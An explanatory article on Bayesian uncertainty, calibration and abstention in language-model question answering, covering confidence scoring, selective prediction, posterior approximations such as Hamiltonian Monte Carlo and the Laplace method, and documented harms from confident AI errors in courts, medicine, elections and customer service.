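# Bayesian uncertainty and abstention in question answering, and the harm of confident errors

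## Question answering, confidence and the option to abstain

Question answering is the task of taking a question in ordinary language and returning an answer. The question may come with a list of possible answers or a passage that contains the answer. Otherwise, the system must rely on what it learned in training, which is stored in its weights, the numbers that determine how a neural network turns input into output. Most such systems are now language models, networks that learn to continue text. Unless someone builds in an option to abstain, they answer every question, and their answers to obscure questions are as fluent as their answers to easy ones.

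One remedy is to let the system abstain when its answer is likely to be wrong, either by saying "I don't know" or by passing the question to someone else. To do this, it needs a numerical estimate of how reliable each answer is and a rule for when to abstain based on that estimate. Bayesian methods can produce the estimate by considering many plausible settings of the model's weights instead of one. They are mainly aimed at confident errors, which are wrong answers with the same score or wording as right ones.

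### How a model assigns probabilities to answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. This makes confidence easy to measure on multiple choice questions. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, gave models a question with four options, followed by the word "Answer:", and read off the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D. They took the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, and that probability as its confidence.

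An answer of several tokens takes more work. Its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed with the question and the earlier tokens already in place. In practice one adds logarithms:

$$\log P(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=0}^{m-1}\log p(y_i\mid x,y_0,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

Here $x$ is the question and $y$ is an answer of $m$ tokens. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), which documents how evaluators compute such scores, warns that each extra token multiplies the probability by another number below one, so the comparison often favours the shortest answer. Suppose one option is a single token with probability 0.30 and another has three tokens at 0.60 each. The longer option has a probability of 0.6³, or about 0.22, so it ranks below the shorter one. Dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens reverses the ranking, because the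 longer option then scores 0.60 per token against 0.30. Anyone who sets a threshold on such a score has to know whether it was normalised by length.

Confidence is also harder to measure in free text, because one answer can be worded in many ways. A model asked "What is the capital of France?" may reply "Paris" or "It's Paris", and neither string's probability is the probability that the model will answer Paris. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measure confidence in an answer as the total probability of all strings with that meaning. There are too many strings to list, so they estimate this total by sampling many replies to the same question, using a second language model to reduce each reply to a short canonical answer, and counting how often each answer appears. If 70 of 100 replies reduce to Paris, the estimated confidence in Paris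 is 0.70.

### Why a high probability is not knowledge

This arithmetic does not make the probability a measure of truth. Training on text rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, including their mistakes. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) cites the TruthfulQA benchmark, on which models reproduce familiar human misconceptions.

Probabilities attached to answers are usually tested for calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. Of all the answers given at 70% confidence, for example, 70% should be correct. A common summary measure is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, one groups answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight. The best possible score is zero.

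Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models, which are trained only to predict text, do well on this test when they answer directly. They argue that if a model were 70% confident on some class of questions but right on only 60% of them, shifting a little probability away from the answers it rated most likely would lower its prediction error. If that shift is easy to learn, training should already have made it. They prove part of this argument and support the rest with experiments. The argument fails when a model writes out its reasoning before answering, because it cannot predict at the start which answer it will reach. It also fails when developers train the model further on a different objective.

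Most people use language models that have been through instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six open-weight models before and after instruction tuning on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge in 57 subjects. All six became more accurate but worse calibrated. The smaller Qwen3 model's accuracy rose from 68% to 73%, while its calibration error rose from 0.04 to 0.24. The models have 4 to 70 billion parameters and the size of the effect varies a good deal between them, so the figures are weak evidence about any particular commercial assistant.

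A model can also assign high probability to a wrong answer when it is able to give the right one. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, selected questions that a model consistently answered correctly, then added a harmless preamble, such as a child asking for help with a school project, after which some answers were wrong. With the base version of the Mistral model, about 20% of those wrong answers had a first-token probability above 0.5; with the instruction-tuned version, about 20% had a probability of 0.9 or higher. *HACK* (2025) reports that 9% to 43% of such errors are high-certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. A confidence filter might catch the remaining errors, which are the majority and have lower certainty. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace many falsehoods to guessing under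 uncertainty.

### Averaging over many settings of the weights

Ordinary training produces a point estimate, a single set of weights. Other sets would have fitted the training data about as well but might answer a rare question differently. The probabilities from a single set don't reflect that disagreement, and Bayesian inference is one way to include it.

A coin shows the mechanism. Suppose a coin is one of three kinds, which land heads 20%, 50% or 80% of the time, and nothing favours one kind over another. The *prior*, the belief before any data, is one third for each. Two tosses both give heads. The *likelihood* is the probability of that result under each kind: 0.04, 0.25 and 0.64. Multiply prior by likelihood, rescale so that the three numbers add up to one, and the result is the *posterior*, the belief after the data: about 0.04, 0.27 and 0.69. To predict the next toss, take each kind's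 chance of heads, weight it by the posterior and add:

0.04 × 0.2 + 0.27 × 0.5 + 0.69 × 0.8 ≈ 0.69

This is the *posterior predictive*. A point estimate, using only the best-fitting kind of coin, would have given heads a probability of 0.80. The average is less extreme because two tosses have not ruled out the fair coin.

For a neural network, settings of the weights take the place of the kinds of coin. Di Sipio (2025), in *Toward Ethical AI Through Bayesian Uncertainty in Neural Question Answering*, writes the prediction as

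$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal{D})=\int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D})\,d\theta$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ an answer, $\mathcal{D}$ the training data and $\theta$ one complete setting of the weights. In words: ask every possible setting of the weights how probable the answer is, give each reply a weight equal to how plausible that setting is in the light of the data, and add up the replies. The integral sign replaces the sum because weights vary continuously. No one can compute this exactly for a large network, so every working system approximates the posterior and averages over a limited number of samples from it.

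Averaging helps only where plausible settings disagree. If they all favour the same wrong answer, the posterior predictive favours it just as confidently. Di Sipio shows such a case in a small demonstration with three-option questions, where the Bayesian part of the model assigns high confidence to an incorrect option.

### Two sources of uncertainty

Had the coin come up heads 16 times in 20 tosses, the posterior would put about 98% on the third kind and the predictive probability would be 0.79. There would be little doubt left about which kind of coin it is, but the next toss would still be uncertain, however many more tosses we observed. Uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge, and that more data could reduce, is called *epistemic*, while uncertainty that belongs to the question itself is called *aleatoric*.

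Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so more text would reduce it. For example, "In what year did the railway reach Tartu?" has one correct answer, but a model that saw little text about Estonian railways will be unsure of it. More text would not help with "Who won the election?", which names no country or year, so the model would have to ask the user which election they mean. Simhi and colleagues likewise list gaps in knowledge and ambiguous input among the separate origins of low certainty in language models. The two are harder to separate in practice, since a question can be both obscure and ambiguous.

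The posterior over a model's weights can be used to distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, but a single probability cannot. Suppose two yes-or-no questions each have a posterior predictive probability of 0.5 for "yes". On the first, every plausible setting of the weights gives 0.5, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. On the second, half the settings give 0.95 and half give 0.05, so the uncertainty is epistemic. A point estimate would give 0.5 on the first question and either 0.95 or 0.05 on the second, a confident answer that the data do not justify.

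### Answering selectively

A system that abstains has three parts, and Chen (2026), in *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference*, sets them out compactly. A predictor $f$ produces an answer. A confidence function $g$ assigns it a score, and a threshold $\gamma$ decides what happens next:

$$h(x)=\begin{cases}f(x) & \text{if } g(x)\ge\gamma\\ \text{“I don't know”} & \text{if } g(x)<\gamma\end{cases}$$

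The simplest confidence score is the probability the model assigns to its top answer, called MaxProb. Every selective prediction method is a proposal for a better confidence score $g$, a better threshold $\gamma$, or a model whose probabilities make MaxProb work better.

If a system answers $C$ questions correctly and $E$ wrongly out of $N$, its *coverage* is $(C+E)/N$, the share of questions it answers, and its *selective risk* is $E/(C+E)$, the share of its answers that are wrong. Neither measure is very informative alone. A system that never answers makes no errors, but its coverage is zero and its selective risk, as Terven and colleagues note, is undefined. Raising the confidence threshold for answering lowers coverage and usually lowers selective risk too. To compare systems, researchers often set a limit on selective risk and report the largest coverage each system reaches within it,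 called *coverage at risk*.

Abstaining in this sense differs from identifying questions that have no answer. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, note that some tests contain questions that no person or system could answer from the passage supplied, whereas a selective system should abstain whenever its own answer would be wrong, even if others would find the question easy. The questions that should be refused therefore vary from model to model.

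### Calibration is not enough

A model can be well calibrated and still lack what it needs to abstain. In *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction*, Wieczorek, Daun and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that is right on a fixed percentage of questions and states that percentage as its confidence on every question. Model A in the table works this way. All three models in the table are imaginary, and each is right on 70 questions out of 100.

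| Model | Confidence | Correct answers | Calibration error | ROC AUC | What a threshold can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 on all 100 | 70 | 0 | 0.50 | Answer all with 30% wrong, or answer none |
| B | 0.95 on 60, 0.325 on 40 | 57 and 13 | 0 | 0.86 | Answer 60 with 5% wrong |
| C | 0.65 on 60, 0.55 on 40 | 57 and 13 | 0.27 | 0.86 | Answer 60 with 5% wrong |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its score is useless for abstention because it is the same for right and wrong answers. Model C is badly calibrated but abstains as well as model B, because a threshold of 0.60 divides its answers in the same way. Abstention here depends on the order of the scores. ROC AUC measures that order as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

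Calibration still matters in two cases. The first is when the threshold for answering is set as a probability. If model C answered only when its confidence was at least 85%, it would never answer, though 57 of its top 60 answers are correct. The second is when miscalibration differs between kinds of question, because this distorts the ranking of answers by confidence. Kamath and colleagues trained a model on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on an even mix of SQuAD and unfamiliar questions. The model was overconfident on the unfamiliar ones, so its wrong answers to them moved up the ranking. With MaxProb, it could answer 48% of the mix while staying 80% accurate. A small separate classifier, trained to predict the model's mistakes, raised that to 56%. A perfect ordering of the same answers would have allowed 75%.

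### Where the reject option came from

The option to abstain is decades older than neural question answering. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, studied machines that read characters blurred by worn print, and looked for the design that makes the fewest errors at a given rejection rate. In a second paper, in 1970, Chow derived the general relation between errors and rejections. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, point out that both papers assume the designer fully knows the underlying probabilities. They named the field "selective classification" and asked what a system can achieve when it has to learn from examples. One of their methods, which resembles a Bayesian approach, keeps every candidate rule that fits the training data and answers only where all of them agree. If the true rule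 is among the candidates and the data contain no noise, the system never errs, but with infinitely many candidates it may have to abstain on everything. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the approach to deep networks for images. On ImageNet, their system answered for almost 60% of images, with a guarantee, at 99.9% probability, that the correct label would be missing from the network's top five guesses at most 2% of the time when it answered.

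Question answering had its own tradition of abstaining. The shared tasks ResPubliQA and QA4MRE let systems leave questions unanswered, and IBM's Watson, built for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, checked proposed answers in a separate stage. In 2020, Kamath and colleagues combined this tradition with selective prediction for neural models trained as one piece. Terven and colleagues have since applied the framework to a 14-billion-parameter language model answering trivia from memory. They trained a selector, a small add-on that judges each proposed answer. Compared with the model's own calibrated confidence, the selector raised coverage on TriviaQA from 20% to 31% and cut selective risk from 23% to 14.5%. It also beat the model's own confidence on the NQ-Open dataset, but scored worse there than a system that never answers under a scoring rule that penalizes mistakes.

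## What confident wrong answers do

A wrong answer loses a point on a trivia benchmark, but in ordinary use people have put wrong answers into court filings, followed them as dietary advice and bought plane tickets because of them. The evidence for these harms is uneven. Courts have documented well over a thousand cases. In medicine, the best-known case is a single poisoning, and the doctors who described it never saw the chat. On elections, researchers have counted wrong answers but not the voters who acted on them.

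None of these records includes the probability a model assigned to its answer. The errors count as confident because of how they were worded, and nobody knows whether a score computed inside the model would have flagged them.

### Invented citations in court

Courts keep the fullest record of these errors, because a judge or opposing lawyer can look up any citation, and a written decision often follows when the cited case doesn't exist. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a list kept by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, collects decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone relied on material an AI system had invented. The list held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it held 2,184, of which 1,492 came from the United States, according to the company Vaquill. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports 574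 cases in American courts in the first half of 2026, compared with 526 in all of 2025.

These are counts of errors that somebody noticed. Nobody knows how many filings contain AI-written text, so the database can't yield an error rate, and some of its growth may come from judges checking more carefully. It is more informative about the kinds of errors. According to Legal Reader, LawDistrict analyzed 3,609 errors and found that 53% were citations of cases that do not exist, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases, and 20% were quotations that do not appear in the opinion.

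The landmark case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court questioned them, they stood by the decisions and submitted what they took to be copies, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, mainly because they kept defending the decisions when they should have corrected the record.

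False citations can harm a client more than the lawyer who files them. In a trademark case in New York, Judge Failla found that 14 of the 60 cases cited in a defence brief were invented. The lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. He then filed two more documents with false citations, one in reply to the court's demand for an explanation. On 5 February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment, so the client lost without a ruling on the merits. In October the judge ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs, as Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) recounts. The judge was punishing a repeated refusal to verify, so the case doesn't show what penalty a single false answer would bring.

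Most penalties are milder. In May 2026 a Louisiana judge, Jerry Edwards Jr, fined a lawyer $1,000 for seven false or misrepresented quotations and ordered a three-hour course on AI, but still granted part of the motion. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers win despite such errors because they were right on the merits, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). A federal court ordered an Oregon lawyer to pay far more, $109,700 in sanctions and costs, which KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) describes as a possible record. Opponents and courts also lose time searching for cases that don't exist.

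### Invented references in a government report

In 2025, Deloitte Australia delivered a report to an Australian government department, for about A$440,000, on the computer system that automatically penalises welfare recipients. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, found that the report cited works that do not exist and attributed a made-up quotation to a federal judge. Deloitte agreed in October 2025 to repay the last instalment of its fee, the Associated Press reported. In a corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a language model. The department said that the recommendations still stood.

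Rudge noticed the problem partly because the report credited a Sydney law professor with a book outside the professor's field. A reader who didn't know the professor's field would have had no reason to question the reference.

### Medical advice

In the best-known medical case, a 60-year-old man who had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) asked ChatGPT about removing chloride from his diet. He then replaced salt with sodium bromide he had bought online. Three months later he arrived at an emergency department with paranoia and hallucinations, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*. Doctors diagnosed bromism, which is poisoning from long exposure to bromide, and published the case in August 2025.

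This anecdote is hazy because the doctors could not obtain the chat log. According to Health Tech World's *Journal warns against using ChatGPT for health*, the man told them he had read that bromide could replace chloride, though probably for other purposes such as cleaning. If that qualification came from ChatGPT, its answer included a warning of sorts, which did not stop him. Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) criticises newspaper headlines for sensationalising a less dramatic report.

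A randomised experiment gives firmer evidence about what happens when members of the public ask a chatbot medical questions. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read a scenario, such as a student with a sudden and very severe headache. They had to choose among five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and list the conditions they had considered. Doctors had decided the right answers beforehand. Three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used their usual methods, mostly internet search.

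| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group chose what to do as well as the chatbot users did, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. The chatbot users did worse partly because they left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information.

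The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of those were correct. Of the conditions in users' final lists, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. Users had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones, and a reliable signal of confidence might have helped, though Bean and colleagues did not test that. In one extreme case, two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

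The participants were role-playing, so nobody was harmed. The three models are also several generations old, so the accuracy figures are a poor guide to current assistants. People may still have trouble using the information that newer models give them, but finding out would require a new experiment.

### Voting rules

In autumn 2026, before the US midterm elections, the consultancy Dewey Square Group put real voter questions to seven chatbots and AI search tools for a nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports the October results. Of the answers about voting logistics, 13.9% were wrong or out of date. In 5.9%, the error could have led someone to miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step.

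The error rate depended more on the chatbot than on the question. On voting questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that some safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers ran part of the test through its programming interface. The nonprofit said it had compared the interface with the public website and found similar results.

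In one exchange that NPR saw, a user asked Claude when the election in Michigan's 4th congressional district was and how to vote, and Claude gave deadlines for registering online and by mail that were later than the real ones. Arab News' *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* reports that in a separate test by the start-up Forum AI, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash gave 3 November as the last day to request a mail-in ballot in Pennsylvania, which was a week too late. Giving a deadline that is too late is more harmful than giving one that is too early, because voters who believe it may lose their vote rather than just hurry.

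These tests counted answers and did not follow voters, so it is unknown whether anyone lost a vote. Exposure is large, with two in five Americans saying in a survey cited by Arab News that they had used AI tools to search for election information. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe tested chatbots during Hungary's 2026 election and found unreliable voting advice, but it did not claim any effect on the result, according to Digital Trends' *Yet another study says AI is bad for elections*.

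### Why a confident tone makes an error worse

Readers could easily have caught many of these errors if they had been given a reason to check. Election offices publish their deadlines, and a legal database shows within minutes whether a case exists.

An assistant whose tone never varies gives readers no reason to check one answer rather than another. Suppose it answers 100 questions in the same assured style and gets 10 wrong. A reader who wants to catch the errors has to check all 100 answers. If the assistant instead marks 20 answers as doubtful, and 8 of the 10 errors are among them, the reader can catch those 8 with a fifth of the work. Only 2 errors remain among the 80 unmarked answers, even though the model is no more accurate than before. Marking every answer as doubtful would again leave the reader unable to tell which ones to check, which is why a standing notice that AI can make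 mistakes helps little.

High accuracy can make the problem worse. Charlotin told KIOS that lawyers keep getting caught because AI is "just too good — but not perfect". Someone who has checked fifty answers and found no errors probably won't check the next one. In the Louisiana case, a law clerk had caught invented quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to fix them, believed the result was accurate and filed it without reading it through.

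The appearance of an answer also reveals little about its accuracy. Legal citations all follow the same format, so a model can correctly format a citation to a case that never happened, and no lawyer knows every real case. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news and found that the most professional-looking answers with the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain buried factual errors, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. If that is right, readers who trust polished answers more will accept more errors. However, Forum AI used its own AI model to grade the answers, so people still need to check the finding.

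Errors spread once a reader accepts them. The lawyers in *Mata* submitted invented cases to a judge, and the judge's staff and opposing counsel then had to look for them. Legal research databases have had to decide how to represent invented authorities, a problem that UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses. Errors can also start outside AI tools, which then repeat them. In late October 2026 AFP's fact-checkers debunked a video, probably altered with AI, in which a supposed former student accused a Senate candidate in Texas of sexual misconduct. Google's AI Overview, Gemini and Copilot all repeated the accusation when the monitoring group NewsGuard asked about it. Microsoft explained that little reliable information had been available at the time, and AFP later found the tools citing fact-checkers, as Arab News reports. Given that lack of information, "I don't know" would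 have been the right answer.

### What wording does to readers

Field cases can't separate the effect of wording from everything else that was going on. Two experiments come closer.

In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed people questions with a language model's answers and explanations, asked how likely each answer was to be correct, and compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence. People overestimated the accuracy of the answers when they read the explanations that models write by default. Longer explanations raised their confidence further, even where the extra length did not improve accuracy.

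The researchers measured two gaps. The calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence in the model's answers and the model's own confidence. The discrimination gap is how much worse people are than the model at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. A discrimination gap means that the model's internal confidence contains information about its reliability that is missing from its text. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers adjusted the wording of the explanations to match the model's internal confidence.

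The model's internal score already contains some of the information a system needs to decide when to abstain, which is encouraging for anyone building one. But wording can convey only what the score contains, so if the score is high on a wrong answer, wording that reflects it more accurately will make the error more persuasive.

*“I'm Not Sure, But...”* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment in which 404 participants answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine and some without. The search engine stated its answers plainly or introduced some of them with an expression of uncertainty. First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." made participants less confident in the system and less inclined to agree with it, and their own answers became more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggested that accuracy improved because participants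 followed fewer of the system's wrong answers, although they still followed some.

Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects in the same direction, but these were not statistically significant, so a designer can't assume that any cautious phrase will work. The experiment also doesn't show whether people keep heeding a hedge after seeing it every day for a month. Wording such as "I'm not sure" still leaves the wrong answer on the screen, whereas abstention removes it. Some participants followed wrong answers despite the hedge, which is an argument for abstention when the stakes are high.

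### Who has to check the answer

In two rulings, courts have rejected companies' defense that the user could have checked a wrong answer.

The older case began in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt's grandmother died and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that a traveller could apply within 90 days of the date the airline issued the ticket, even after the trip. Air Canada's policy excluded requests after travel, and the chatbot's reply linked to the page that said so. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline had not explained why customers should have to double-check one part of its website against another. Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 for flights that should have cost C$979.48, and received the difference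 of C$650.88, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Air Canada never told the tribunal how its chatbot worked, so it may not have been a language model.

The second ruling concerns Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with search results. Two Munich publishers found that a search for their company's name with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, produced an overview that began with "Yes" and described dishonest business practices. The overview had mixed them up with other companies, and the article it cited as its main source did not mention the publishers. In LG München I (2026), decided on 28 May, the Munich Regional Court treated the text as Google's own statement and granted most of the injunction the publishers wanted, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

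Google argued that users could follow the links and that they know not to trust AI output blindly. The court answered that the author of a statement is normally still liable even if readers could disprove it by further research. It compared the overview to a newspaper headline that makes sense on its own, which a publisher is responsible for even when people read no further. The overview was complete in itself and had no sign that it might be unreliable, so users had no reason to check it. The judges added that if everyone had to treat the overviews as unreliable and open every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness that Google claimed for it.

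Some evidence supports the court's view of users. *Google haftet für Fehler von «AI Overview»*, published by swissvox, cites a 2025 Pew Research Center finding that only about 1% of users click the source links in these summaries.

The judgment came in interim proceedings, where the publishers sought an injunction and not damages, and Google has said it will appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). The court also left room for a milder rule under which a provider must check a statement only after someone complains, but Google would still have lost under that rule because the publishers had complained twice. An Australian lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Court holds Google liable for inaccurate AI Overviews* points out that a system may word each answer differently, so claimants in other countries may struggle to prove what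 other users saw.

Neither ruling decides what would have happened if the system had expressed doubt about the particular claim. The Munich court gave some weight to the absence of such doubt, so a specific warning might influence a court. Relying on one would be rash, since a false accusation can damage a company even when it is hedged.

### When a missing answer does harm

Abstention also harms people, but the harm is harder to find because a person who gets no answer leaves no false citation behind. LawDistrict found that 60% of the US cases in Charlotin's database involved people representing themselves. Some of them turn to a chatbot because they can't afford a lawyer. If it answers "I don't know", they may have nobody else to ask, whereas a law firm would have someone look the case up.

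A system that abstained on both haemorrhage messages would have spared one user dangerous advice but withheld correct emergency advice from the other. In the October test, about 86% of the answers about voting logistics were neither wrong nor out of date. A chatbot that refused all such questions would avoid the errors in the other 14%, but some voters who now get a correct deadline might give up before finding it elsewhere.

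How much harm a missing answer does depends on what the person does next. Bean and colleagues' control group had no assigned chatbot and did no worse, which suggests that losing the answer does little harm when people have a search engine and time to use it. The scenarios did not test people who have neither. The evidence of harm from silence therefore rests mostly on inferences like this one, while courts have documented names and sums of money in cases of harm from wrong answers. That difference partly reflects which harms get recorded, so it would be a mistake to assume that abstaining does no harm.

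## Getting a posterior over the model's weights

Any usable posterior over a large network's weights is an approximation, and most methods get one by treating nearly all of the weights as known with certainty. Some methods do most of their extra computation during training, while others do it each time the system answers a question.

### Why the exact posterior is out of reach

Bayes' rule, the multiplying and rescaling from the coin example, becomes this fraction for a network:

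$$p(\theta\mid\mathcal D)=\frac{p(\mathcal D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{\int p(\mathcal D\mid\theta')\,p(\theta')\,d\theta'}$$

The numerator is easy to compute for any one setting $\theta$. We run the model over the training data, see how probable it made the right answers, and multiply by the prior. The denominator integrates the same product over all possible settings. Trying ten values for each of only 100 weights would mean computing it for $10^{100}$ combinations. In a few simple models, such as linear regression with Gaussian noise, we can solve the integral with algebra. Wang, Shi and colleagues point out in *BLoB* (2024) that a language model's nonlinear layers make this impossible.

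Even an approximate posterior is hard to store. The natural candidate is a Gaussian, which needs a mean for every weight and a covariance for every pair of weights. As Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) note in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, the covariance matrix for a model with 7 billion weights would have 7 billion rows and 7 billion columns.

### Treating a small part as uncertain

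The usual remedy is to freeze nearly all the weights and compute a posterior only for the rest. One candidate is the answer head, the last layer, which turns the network's internal representation into a score for each answer. The other is a LoRA adapter. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, fine-tunes a model by leaving each large weight matrix $W_0$ as it is and adding the product of two thin matrices:

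$$W=W_0+BA$$

A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix $W_0$ holds 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows, so together they hold 65,536 numbers. The adapter that Yang and colleagues used for the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 had about 6 million weights. A full covariance matrix for those weights would still have 36 trillion entries, or about 144 terabytes at four bytes each, so adapters need further shortcuts.

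Yang and colleagues argue that Bayesian methods are most useful in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning datasets are small, fine-tuned models tend to be overconfident, and fine-tuning takes so much less computation than the original training that there is room for more.

The drawback is that the frozen weights remain a point estimate. Suppose a model learned a wrong date for the railway to Tartu during its original training, and the fine-tuning set contains nothing about railways. Every sample from the adapter's posterior is added to the same frozen weights, which encode the wrong date. The samples may still disagree about the date, but their spread was not fitted to the text the date came from.

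### Sampling a small head

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo avoids the integral altogether. It only ever compares two settings of the weights, and the integral cancels out of the comparison. The method treats the weights as the position of a ball rolling over a landscape of height

$$U(\theta)=-\log p(\mathcal D\mid\theta)-\log p(\theta)$$

so that plausible settings lie in the valleys. Each round works as follows:

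1. Give the ball a random momentum $m$.
2. Follow its path for a number of small steps, using the gradient of $U$ as the slope.
3. Compute the total energy $H=U(\theta)+\tfrac12\lVert m\rVert^2$ at the start and the end. A perfect simulation would conserve it, so any difference is numerical error.
4. Move to the new position with probability $\min(1,e^{H_{\text{start}}-H_{\text{end}}})$, and otherwise stay put.

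Over many rounds, the positions form a sample from the posterior. The popular NUTS version decides for itself how long each path should be.

Di Sipio applied NUTS to three-option questions. DistilBERT, a small pretrained text encoder, turned each question-option pair into 768 numbers, and a logistic regression head mapped all 2,304 numbers to three scores. The head has around 7,000 weights, few enough for full sampling. The encoder is frozen, so its outputs can be computed once and reused in every round.

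This method is useful because it doesn't assume the posterior has a particular shape. In a warm-up exercise on measurements of iris flowers, Di Sipio found that some pairs of weights were correlated and that some posteriors had more than one peak, which a single Gaussian would miss. With enough rounds, the sample approaches the true posterior of the head.

It still didn't prevent confident errors. This was the Bayesian model, mentioned earlier, that gave high confidence to an incorrect option, so a crude approximation probably didn't cause that error. The data set had only 30 questions, far too few to determine 7,000 weights, so along most directions in weight space the posterior is just the prior.

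Each sampling step needs a gradient over the whole training set, so the amount of computation grows quickly. *Uncertainty-Aware Adaptation of Large Language Models for Protein-Protein Interaction Analysis* (2025) states that sampling can require too much computation for an adapter with millions of weights, and uses the Laplace approximation as a compromise.

### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation starts from a model that someone has already trained in the ordinary way, and fits a Gaussian around the result.

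1. Train until the weights maximise $\log p(\mathcal D\mid\theta)+\log p(\theta)$. With a Gaussian prior, this is ordinary training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The result is the maximum a posteriori estimate, $\theta_{\text{MAP}}$.
2. Measure the curvature there, meaning how sharply the quantity falls as the weights move away from the peak. A sharp fall means that the data leave little doubt about a weight.
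3. Invert the curvature to get the covariance:

$$p(\theta\mid\mathcal D)\approx\mathcal N\big(\theta_{\text{MAP}},\,(F+\lambda I)^{-1}\big)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the prior precision, which is one divided by the prior variance, and $F$ is the Fisher information:

$$F=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb E_{y\sim p(y\mid x_n,\theta)}\Big[\nabla_\theta\log p(y\mid x_n,\theta)\;\nabla_\theta\log p(y\mid x_n,\theta)^{\top}\Big]$$

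The Fisher information measures how strongly the log-probabilities of the model's own answers respond to a small change in the weights. It is never negative, unlike the raw second derivatives of the loss, which can produce negative variances.

A classifier with a single weight $w$ shows the whole procedure. It gives "yes" the probability $\sigma(wx)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Suppose there are ten training examples, all with input $x=1$, that training ends at a probability of 0.8, and that the prior precision is 1. The weight is then $\ln(0.8/0.2)\approx1.39$. Each example adds $x^2\,p(1-p)=0.8\times0.2=0.16$ to the Fisher information, so ten add 1.6. The variance of the weight is

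$$\frac{1}{1.6+1}\approx0.38$$

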